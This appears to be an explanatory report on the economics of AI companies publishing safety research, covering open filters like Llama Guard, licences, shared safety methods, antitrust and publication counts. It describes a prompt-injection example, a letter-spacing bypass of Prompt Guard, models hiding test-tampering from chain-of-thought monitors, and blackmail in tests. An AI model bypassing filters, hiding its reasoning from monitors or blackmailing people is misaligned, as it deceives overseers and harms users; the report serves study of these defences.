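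Meta released LlamaFirewall on the same day to protect AI agents from *prompt injection*, a danger that ordinary chatbots mostly avoid. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. For example, an agent summarizing an email might find an instruction to forward the user's passwords to a stranger.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes three defences for AI agents. PromptGuard 2 scans text for attempts to override the agent's instructions. Agent Alignment Checks, which the paper calls experimental, read the agent's reasoning for signs that it has stopped pursuing the user's goal. CodeShield looks for security flaws in code that the agent writes. Developers can also add their own simple checks.

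Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products, so the tool is valuable to the company even if no one else adopts it. The two-decision model predicts that companies will fund and give away safety research like filters, which are fairly cheap, useful internally and helpful to another product.

### Are these tools open source?

Only some of the protection tools that Meta calls open source have an open-source licence. According to a copy of Purple Llama's description on Ecosyste.ms, a site that catalogues software projects, Meta released its security benchmarks and CodeShield under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It released each version of Llama Guard under the licence of a Llama model instead.

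The first version had the Llama 2 licence. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023), that licence forbids using the model to train other language models and requires special permission from Meta for any service with more than 700 million monthly users. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that an open-source licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of work. It made the same complaint about Llama 3 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

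Some versions of Llama Guard also carry licence restrictions for people and companies in the European Union. Microsoft's catalogue page for *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* says the licence gives no rights in the Llama 3.2 models that handle images to people living in the EU or companies based there. They can use a product that contains the filter but can't build one. Llama Guard 4 comes under the Llama 4 licence, which appears to have the same restriction, based on a clause quoted in a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum.

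Meta's limit of 700 million users makes commercial sense because it affects only a handful of companies, which are also Meta's largest potential rivals, and leaves almost everyone Meta might want as a customer free to use the filter. The limit reduces free riding without discouraging adoption, but the protection is weak because a giant rival could still read the paper and train its own filter.

### Why makers of open-weight models gain most

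Customers of a private model get a filter as part of the service, but a company that releases weights can't filter what other people do with their copies. A bank considering an open-weight model will want to know what will stop the model from encouraging a customer to self-harm. Regulators ask similar questions. If the bank would have to build a filter from scratch, it might choose another company's private model instead.

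The complements argument is less direct here because the model is often free too, so the maker has to profit from something else. Lerner and Tirole point out that the chip maker Intel would gain if free Linux replaced Windows, because cheaper operating systems would help sell computers. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, might similarly gain if the models its apps depend on became cheap and widely supported. Google can hope that developers who start with its open-weight Gemma models will later pay for its cloud services.

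The releases fit this reasoning. OpenAI offered moderation as an online service for years without releasing the weights of its classifiers. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, and less than three months later it released a filter that developers could download. Alibaba's Qwen team, which also makes open-weight models, introduced Qwen3Guard in September 2025 (Qwen, 2025). The French company Mistral has since released a 3-billion-parameter filter (Mistral AI, *Introducing Shieldstral*). Anthropic, which had no open-weight model to promote, described its classifiers in a 2025 paper but didn't release them.

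However, some companies may be more open than others and release both models and filters for that reason. OpenAI is the most useful case because it changed what it released soon after it began to offer modern open-weight models. But that change may have another explanation, since gpt-oss also gave OpenAI a base for a filter it could release without exposing its private models.

### Does Meta still support its filters?

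Meta has become less committed to open weights since it released Llama Guard. It kept its first Muse Spark models, which succeeded Llama, private. In July 2026 it closed the Llama API, an online service that had offered Llama Guard 4, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Meta 将于明日下线 Llama API 公共预览版* (2026). It began releasing weights again that August with a small model, Muse Glimmer (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026), and released a much larger one, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) described the October release as a change of direction.

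Meta still keeps its best models private. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, places Muse Spark Open behind the leading Chinese open-weight models, while Meta's private Muse Wonder models, announced a few days earlier, are close to the best in the world. This fits economic research on open source. Lerner and Tirole thought companies would be most tempted to release products that were falling behind, and Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes found in a theoretical model that firms with weaker products are generally more inclined to open some of their technology. Meta may also think its strongest models are too dangerous to release.

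The filters seem to have received less attention than the models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model additional safety training because anyone can run it, but doesn't mention Llama Guard. Lambert quotes the model card, which recommends adding guardrails suited to each use but doesn't name any. Meta does not appear to have released a Llama Guard for the Muse family, and little public evidence shows how actively it maintains the versions from April 2025. Developers can still use these with Muse, since they read text from any model. But Mozilla.ai, whose library of filters supports Llama Guard 3, deliberately left out version 4.

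Meta may still care about safety. Free filters can support its model business no matter who makes them. By October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba were all giving away filters that could work with Meta's models, so Meta had less to gain from releasing another of its own. The additional training also lets the model do part of a filter's job itself.

A company that supports a free tool to promote another product has little commercial reason to continue once that product changes or someone else supplies the tool. If that happened to Llama Guard, developers who rely on it could keep the weights they have downloaded, but they would have to adapt the filter to new dangers themselves.

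### What Google and OpenAI released

Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024, alongside Gemma Scope. A developer gives ShieldGemma a rule and a piece of text, and it estimates the probability that the text breaks the rule. The first version covered sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. ShieldGemma 2, released in March 2025, checks images.

| | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | gpt-oss-safeguard |
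| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released by | Meta | Google | OpenAI |
| First release | December 2023 | July 2024 | October 2025 |
| Built from | Llama 2, later versions of Llama | Gemma 2, then Gemma 3 | gpt-oss |
| Output | Safe or unsafe, with categories | Probability of a violation | Decision with written reasoning |
| Licence | Llama licences, with restrictions | Gemma terms, with restrictions | Apache 2.0, an open-source licence |

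OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that reason about whether a text complies with a policy the developer writes. A gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating. Developers can change the policy at any time and read the model's reasoning to see why it reached its decision. Llama Guard also accepts new categories, but it doesn't explain its decisions.

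OpenAI developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power, so even a free filter could be expensive to run. To reduce the cost, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out suspicious text and sends only that text to the slower model.

In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard applied several policies at once better than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger model, but did slightly worse on ToxicChat. OpenAI also says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, so a company with enough data may be better off building its own.

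### ROOST and shared tools

OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that launched in February 2025 with backing from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. McKay puts ROOST's funding at $27 million in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. ROOST tested gpt-oss-safeguard, helped write its documentation and started a community where developers share advice on open safety models.

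ROOST resembles the consortium that Lerner and Tirole thought could limit free riding, since its backers can split the cost of tools that none of them would pay for alone. This reduces free riding but doesn't eliminate it, because companies that don't contribute can still use the tools.

ROOST, a nonprofit, has no model business to favour, so it can also make a promise of neutrality that a company may find hard to keep. When Netscape released part of its web browser's code in 1998, it received only about two dozen contributions from outside developers in the first year. Lerner and Tirole attributed this mainly to the tangled code, but they also thought outsiders distrusted Netscape because it had at first reserved the right to sell their improvements as part of a proprietary product.

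ROOST's best-known tool, Coop, helps staff review suspicious posts and report child abuse. It began as a start-up's commercial product, which ROOST bought in July 2025 and rebuilt so that organizations could run it themselves. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), the first version, from February 2026, connected to free detection tools from Google, OpenAI and Meta. Organizations can therefore use these competitors' tools together in software that none of the three companies owns.

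Companies still decide how much to share. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including ones nobody has reported before. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that the classifier is free only to organizations that OpenAI approves and that can review and report what it finds. This restriction has a safety benefit, since an offender with unrestricted access could test images until one escaped detection.

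### How well do the filters work?

Companies that make filters also publish many of the comparisons between them. Meta tested its own Llama Guard, and OpenAI tested its own gpt-oss-safeguard. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), published on Red Hat's website, compares Red Hat's filters with another kind. Even when done honestly, such tests can favour the filter whose makers chose the examples and defined harm.

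Test data can also make a filter look more accurate than it will be in use. About 48% of the prompts in Meta's dataset were unsafe, whereas most people who talk to a bank's chatbot want help with their accounts. Suppose a filter catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. On a mixture like Meta's, about 98% of the prompts it flagged would be unsafe. If one prompt in a thousand were unsafe, it would flag 900 unsafe prompts and 19,980 safe ones in every million, so about 96% of the prompts it flagged would be safe.

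Some categories also had very few examples. Meta's dataset contained 89 prompts about self-harm, and Meta used only a quarter of the data for testing, so Llama Guard's score in that category was based on roughly 22 harmful prompts.

Outsiders have found weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. In July 2024, Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence got malicious prompts past the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard by putting spaces between the letters. The filter could still work against people who didn't know the trick, but the bypass showed that a good average score is weak evidence that a filter will stop a determined attacker. Attackers can also download an open-weight filter and practise against it in private.

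Meta designed Llama Guard 4 for English text and leaves developers to test it in other languages. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad (2026) argues that filters need as much scrutiny as the models they protect, including tests in the language and setting where people will use them. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) likewise advise developers to check a filter's accuracy on their own policies. They cite a 1996 case in which a profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from joining the internet provider AOL because the town's name contains an obscene word.

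These limits weaken the case that free filters make AI much safer, but they matter less to the commercial motive. An imperfect filter can still lead a business to adopt a model if the filter is better than one the business could build itself.

### Filters that users can remove

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the filter, and a criminal who wants help with a fraud has no reason to install Llama Guard. The filter mainly helps honest developers whose customers might misuse a product or receive a harmful answer from it. The model's maker wants these developers to adopt its model, so it still benefits commercially from giving away the filter, even though the filter does nothing about some of the most serious misuse.

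Safety training inside the model is harder to avoid than a separate filter. Meta's model card says the training added to Muse Spark Open was meant to make it harder to misuse even without other guardrails. But people who have the weights can train the model further and weaken this protection. So a company that wants to keep an ability away from criminals has to remove it before release or keep the weights private, even if it also gives away a filter.

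### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

A free filter can also help a company shift responsibility to the developers who use its model. If a chatbot harms somebody, the model's maker can say that it supplied a filter and that the developer failed to install, adjust or test it. Lerner and Tirole noted that users worry more about the quality of open-source software than of commercial software, because only commercial software has a vendor who is liable for it.

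It makes sense to give developers some of the responsibility because they know who uses their product and what it is for. Llama Guard 4's default categories include specialized medical, legal and financial advice. Blocking such advice might be sensible in a game but would make a medical chatbot useless. When OpenAI released free policies for protecting teenagers, its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) called them a starting point and said developers are best placed to understand the risks of their own products.

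But developers know less about the model than its maker does, and many small ones can't afford to test it thoroughly. If the maker could fix a fault for $5 million but instead leaves a thousand developers to spend $20,000 each working around it, the maker saves $5 million and the developers spend $20 million. Developers also may not get everything the maker uses. OpenAI says the teen policies don't include all of its internal policies or safeguards.

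The charge is strongest when a company offers a filter instead of doing work that only it can do, such as testing a model before release or training it to refuse dangerous requests. Meta did some of that work on Muse Spark Open and says the model met the company's thresholds for release. The model's licence requires developers to accept an acceptable use policy, and, according to Lambert, companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate agreement to use the model in their products. Meta can therefore earn money from the largest adopters while leaving them to choose, run and pay for the filter.

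## Sharing safety methods to prevent accidents at rivals

A safety method can benefit the company that developed it even if only competitors use it, because a serious accident at one AI company could hurt all of them. Customers might stop trusting AI agents in general, and lawmakers might impose strict rules on all developers, including careful ones. For example, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed hacking incidents, the White House Accord called for the same controls at every frontier developer.

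OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) calls the harm a company suffers from a rival's accident a "shared downside" and argues that it makes companies more willing to cooperate. OpenAI's charter goes further. As Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, OpenAI promises there to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. Nobody has yet tested that promise.

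### What a rival's accident could cost

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe at any developer would wipe out all of it. If sharing a safety method cuts the chance of the catastrophe by one hundredth of a percentage point, the company gains 0.0001 × $500 billion, or $50 million, on average, which would pay for writing up many papers. In the two-decision model, this gain is part of *B*, the side benefits of publishing.

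The gain to society would be much larger. Suppose there are six such companies, and the catastrophe would also cost everyone else $7 trillion.

| Who benefits | Loss in a catastrophe | Value of the lower risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company that shares the method | $0.5 trillion | $50 million |
| Its five rivals | $2.5 trillion | $250 million |
| Everyone else | $7 trillion | $700 million |
| Total | $10 trillion | $1 billion |

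The company gains only 5% of the method's value to society, or $50 million out of $1 billion. If the method cost $200 million to develop, the company would not pay for it on these grounds alone, although society would gain five times the cost. If six companies split the cost, each would pay about $33 million and gain $50 million. But they would not pay $400 million, because their combined gain is only $300 million. The gap between a company's gain and society's also widens as the catastrophe gets worse, since a company can't lose more than it is worth.

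A company may even gain from a rival's smaller accidents. Suppose an accident at a rival has a 20% chance of leading to rules that cost the company $10 billion, and otherwise the company wins $3 billion of the rival's business. Its expected gain of $2.4 billion slightly exceeds its expected loss of $2 billion. People sometimes blame one company for a common problem, as they did when Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests. Companies should therefore have the strongest motive to protect rivals from disasters that would discredit the whole industry, and only a weak motive to protect them from everyday failures such as a chatbot's bad legal advice.

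There seem to be no public estimates of how much an accident at one AI company would cost the others, or of how much any shared method has reduced the risk. The example shows only that the motive to share safety methods could be strong.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators faced a similar problem after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to OpenAI, the industry created and funded a private regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO can evaluate plants and share the results within the industry so other operators can improve their safety.

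The nuclear industry is a good precedent for this motive, but AI companies have more to lose by helping one another. In 1979, most American power companies had regional monopolies, so an operator could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers to it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to many of the same businesses. The nuclear operators also started sharing safety methods only after an accident had made the danger clear.

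In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a self-regulatory organization modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### Safer methods can make companies go faster

Rivals that adopt a shared safety method may decide that the lower risk lets them move faster. Gan's model of three racing companies gives an idea of how much of the safety benefit this could undo.

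In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage of development. Under the baseline assumptions, a year of research cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. If the research were a quarter more productive, a year would cut it to about 27%.

Each company weighs the commercial benefit of arriving earlier against the added risk. When safety research is more productive, an extra month of delay removes less danger, so companies have less reason to wait. They put more of their computing power into making models more capable, which cancels part of the safety gain.

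| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at unchanged speed | Computing power companies then devote to capability | Chance of catastrophe after they speed up | Part of the gain lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | |
| A quarter higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| Half higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

Faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain at these higher levels of productivity. The loss is smaller in the last row than in the one above it because companies have reached the model's speed limit, which is to put 95% of their computing power into capability and keep 5% for safety.

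Like Gan's figures for a common rule, these numbers describe scenarios and are not forecasts. Gan varies the productivity of safety research directly and doesn't model how companies share it, so the results apply to sharing only if sharing makes every company's safety research more productive. The model also holds each company's safety spending fixed, but a company that gets its rivals' methods for free might spend less on its own safety research, which would reduce the gain further.

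Gan's result that complete openness would slow the race is about capability findings. Publishing a safety method doesn't remove the advantage of being first, so it would not slow the race in the same way.

Faster racing makes sharing less valuable, but a company in this scenario would still have plenty of reason to share. Reducing the risk from 75% to 66% would be worth $45 billion to a company with $500 billion at stake.

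### Telling everyone or telling a club

A company that wants to make its rivals safer can share its safety methods with them privately instead of publishing. The main organization for this is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined.

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

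- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as who is trying to break into a model and how
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

A closed group of companies can share details that would be dangerous to publish. If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on every leading model, other developers need the exact prompt to test their defences, but publishing it would also give it to attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers could help either defenders or attackers. It plans to share some tools that it considers too sensitive to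 publish.

Anyone can use a published method to improve a product, but members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive through it only for listed safety and security purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). These conditions should reduce what a company loses by helping a competitor, although it would be hard to catch the competitor's engineers using a shared idea for other purposes.

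The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. The three categories cover problems more than solutions, so a company can learn from the Forum that a jailbreak works and still have to find its own way to stop it.

A company that shares a finding only within a private club of companies loses most of the other benefits of publishing. Recruits and customers never hear about the finding, so it can't impress them, and academics can't build on it. A company should therefore prefer the club mainly for findings that are dangerous to publish or that competitors could use commercially.

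The Forum does not include many of the developers whose accidents its members might fear. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither are any start-ups or smaller companies. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not members either. If half the risk in the earlier example came from non-members, sharing a method only within the Forum would be worth $25 million to the company instead of $50 million. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

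### Testing a rival's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated privately to test each other's models, then published their findings. Felstead lists this kind of cross-testing among the ways that AI companies could work together, because it can reveal blind spots specific to one company. A rival's testers will look for failures that the company's own testers have not thought of.

A rival that tests a company's model has a commercial reason to report the problems it finds, which the company's own staff may lack. But two companies that test each other's models can both gain by being lenient, especially if they want to repeat the exercise. Publishing the results reduces this risk, because outsiders can check them against tests of their own. It also lets other companies learn which problems to look for.

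### A warning that every developer needed

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organizations published a paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a programming task by tampering with the tests.

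The paper warned that developers could easily lose this way of monitoring models. If they penalize a model whenever it writes about cheating, for example, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. Other kinds of training might make the reasoning unreadable or move it out of the text. The researchers urged developers to measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release the model.

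Sharing this warning only within a group of six would have left out other developers who could make the same mistake, including those in China and start-ups that nobody has heard of yet. The warning also gave attackers little help and revealed little that a competitor could sell, so the companies had almost nothing to lose by publishing it. They could lose more by following the advice, because a company that could build a stronger model by letting it reason in a form that people can't read would have to give up that advantage or hope that its rivals did too.

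### How competition law limits cooperation

A company can publish a paper without making an agreement with its competitors. Sharing research with them privately carries more legal risk because American antitrust (competition) law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which means examining how each agreement harms and helps competition.

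Sharing a jailbreak so that others can block it is probably legal. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it resembles an agreement to restrict output, which courts may condemn without considering the reasons for it. Just Security says that public safety arguments do poorly even under the rule of reason.

Uncertainty about the law can also discourage lawful cooperation. Company lawyers may take a long time to review an exchange, and busy researchers may not bother to ask them. The uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In June 2026 the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

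The effect is clearest with *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. This can copy the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans in April 2026 to share information about Chinese distillation through the Forum. But Just Security quotes Meserole's testimony that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect it, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Distillation also costs these companies money, so they had a strong commercial reason to talk. That makes it more likely that their legal worries were genuine, and not just an excuse for keeping useful information from rivals.

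Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2015 by exempting the sharing of certain cybersecurity information from antitrust law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would do the same for information about serious AI security risks. Companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes, which could be hard when the exchange also protects their profits. People who advised the sponsors' offices on the bill wrote Just Security's article supporting it.

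The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department. Such agreements are far more controversial than sharing information. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought an exemption while also lobbying for regulations that would keep competitors out (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Days later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already made an agreement to slow down that harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

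Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Forum's agreement supports this view, because its members have shared information since 2025 without an exemption.

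Guidance would probably be enough for most exchanges of safety methods, although it would not stop private lawsuits. Until companies have it, publishing will often be the quickest and legally safest way to help a rival. The legal uncertainty is most harmful when a finding is too dangerous to publish, because companies can then warn other developers only through a private exchange.

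## What companies publish and what they hold back

Publishing may be the safest legal way for a company to help its rivals, but every company keeps some of its safety research private. The motives for publishing suggest which results a company should release and which it should hold back.

| Motive | What a company should publish | What it should hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiting | Papers that show its researchers' skill without helping rivals' products | Methods that make a model both safer and more useful |
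| Reputation | Tests in which its own models do well | Tests in which they do worse than rivals' models |
| Influence over rules | Policies and tests it already uses | Evidence for rules that would be expensive to follow |
| Outside help | Tools that outsiders can run and improve | Work that nobody could continue without access to private models |
| Support for other products | Filters for models that customers run themselves | Filters for models it runs on its own servers |
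| Safer rivals | Warnings and fixes that every developer needs | Details that attackers could use |

The motives for publishing sometimes conflict. Publishing a test result that shows a company's best-selling model lying would interest recruits and warn rivals, but it could put off customers. Training on human feedback made rivals' models safer, but it also made them better products.

The formats companies choose fit the table fairly well. Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope for its open-weight models and not for Gemini, and Anthropic described its safety classifiers in a paper without releasing them. But the explanations came from cases like these, so the cases are a weak test of them. Counts of published papers are more independent evidence, at least about which topics companies publish on.

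### Which topics companies write about

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for every paper on building safer AI that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to one topic. They also considered how three incentives would affect a company's interest in each topic: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful products. The table summarizes their reasoning.

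| Topic | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Fewer offensive answers | Helps block illegal content | Large gain |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 19 | Mostly impresses recruits | Could help with rules on explaining decisions, or hasten them | Indirect, possibly large |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 10 | Fewer public failures | Needed for high-risk uses | Opens up high-risk uses |
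| Safety evaluations | 9 | Backs up claims of safety, unless the model fails | Governments increasingly require them | Some lessons for building better models |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Small | Little, apart from liability for accidents | May limit what a model can do |
| Honesty | 3 | More trust | Unlikely soon | Large gain |
| New designs meant to be safe from the start | 2 | Little | Little for now | Little |
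| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Fewer leaks of personal data | Helps with privacy law | Little |
| Building misaligned models to study them | 1 | Could backfire | Could lead to new rules or lawsuits | Little |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Blame is unclear | Hard to regulate | Growing |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Matters mainly to experts | None known | Little |

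The first four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have at least one fairly strong incentive to research each of them. Companies published few or no papers on topics where their incentives were weak. We would expect this pattern if companies followed their interests. However, the same three people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so they may have looked harder for incentives where they knew there were many papers.

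Honesty is the main exception. Customers highly value a model that doesn't make things up, yet the companies published only three papers on honesty. Delaney and colleagues thought companies might keep such research private because it improves their products. But research on human feedback improves products too, and the companies published more papers on it than on any other topic, possibly because the basic method had been public since 2017 and publishing a refinement gave away less.

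One company's preferences can also look like an industry-wide pattern. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. They credit it with 12 of 17 in one passage, though their final total for the topic is 19. They suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain this better than incentives that apply to every company.

The count also missed some relevant papers. It included only papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there, and the search of a large preprint site relied on keywords in titles. The count therefore left out Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for how AI systems cooperate, so the figure of zero papers on interactions between systems is misleading. The first version omitted other relevant papers because of an error in the researchers' code, which they corrected in September 2024.

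The count is now out of date, but Delaney and colleagues also made predictions. They expected companies to remain reluctant to build misaligned models for study, though they thought Anthropic might continue. Less than a year later, Anthropic published the results of its blackmail tests. Those tests used ordinary models but carried the same risk of alarming the public, as the press backlash showed. The researchers also expected more work on controlling untrusted models if outsiders showed that it was promising. By July 2025, staff from all three companies had signed the joint paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, which is one way to catch a model that can't be trusted.

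### What companies leave to universities

Delaney and colleagues looked only at technical work on building safer models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also includes research on what happens once people use the models. It covers 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

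The researchers divided the credit for papers shared between institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, while bias research had become mainly a university subject.

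Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight risky subjects. They found these words in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The last two columns below show their counts as a share of each group's total output, about 1,527 papers for the companies and 3,578 for the universities.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
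| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

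Strauss and colleagues found that, for their size, companies wrote much less than universities about medicine and misinformation, roughly as much about persuasion and auditing, and twice as much about accuracy, which customers notice and pay for. They conclude that companies badly neglect the harms of products already in use, partly because of commercial incentives, but this conclusion is broader than their figures support.

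Fear of lawsuits can't be the only reason there are so few papers about copyright. Developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, so their lawyers had good reason to discourage papers on the subject, but universities hardly wrote about it either. There were only five papers in total, which is too few to conclude much more.

The data have gaps. The researchers believe they missed OpenAI's full paper on InstructGPT, which had about 13,000 citations. They had no abstract for 92 papers, did not search Meta's website by hand, and used an AI model for much of the sorting. A count of papers also reflects little of the software a company releases. The researchers found only four papers on moderation and filtering, even though Meta and Google had already released filters that anyone could download for free.

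### How much of the output is safety research?

Finke (2026) tried to compare the companies directly in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had Google's Gemini model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. He then fitted a curve to safety's share of each company's work over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, which had the strongest reputation for safety.

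The fall in Anthropic's share is doubtful. A reader told Finke that many of the company's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which he had not searched, and he agreed to add it to a later version. Finke also warned that the uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. Google DeepMind's share may be misleading too, because the company publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots.

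Another criticism of all such estimates is that safety's share of what leading developers publish can be far higher than its share of what they do, because they rarely publish research that would help others build stronger models. For example, a company might have ten safety projects and 90 others. If it publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the others, safety makes up 36% of its publications (five of 14) but only 10% of its research. If it later publishes a fifth of the other projects, safety's share of its publications drops to 22%, although its safety research hasn't changed. Finke suggests that something like this may have happened at Anthropic as the staff who build products such as Claude Code became more vocal.

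Companies also account for only a small part of the field. A 2026 tracker used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come.

Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of those safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Together, the three companies' researchers appear on at most about 10% of the total. Google DeepMind led 42 of its papers. In most of the others, its staff contributed to work that somebody else led, which is an easy way to guide outside research and meet possible recruits.

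Interpretability was the largest topic in the tracker, at 28%, close to its 24% share in Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers. Academics seem to like the subject as much as companies do, so it is probably popular partly because researchers enjoy it and can get it published. Only nine papers were about controlling untrusted models, five were about models built to be misaligned, and three were about biological risks. The number for biology may be low because researchers held back dangerous findings, or because machine-learning conferences don't attract that work. The tracker leaves out blog posts, workshop papers and company reports, where companies publish much of their newest safety research.

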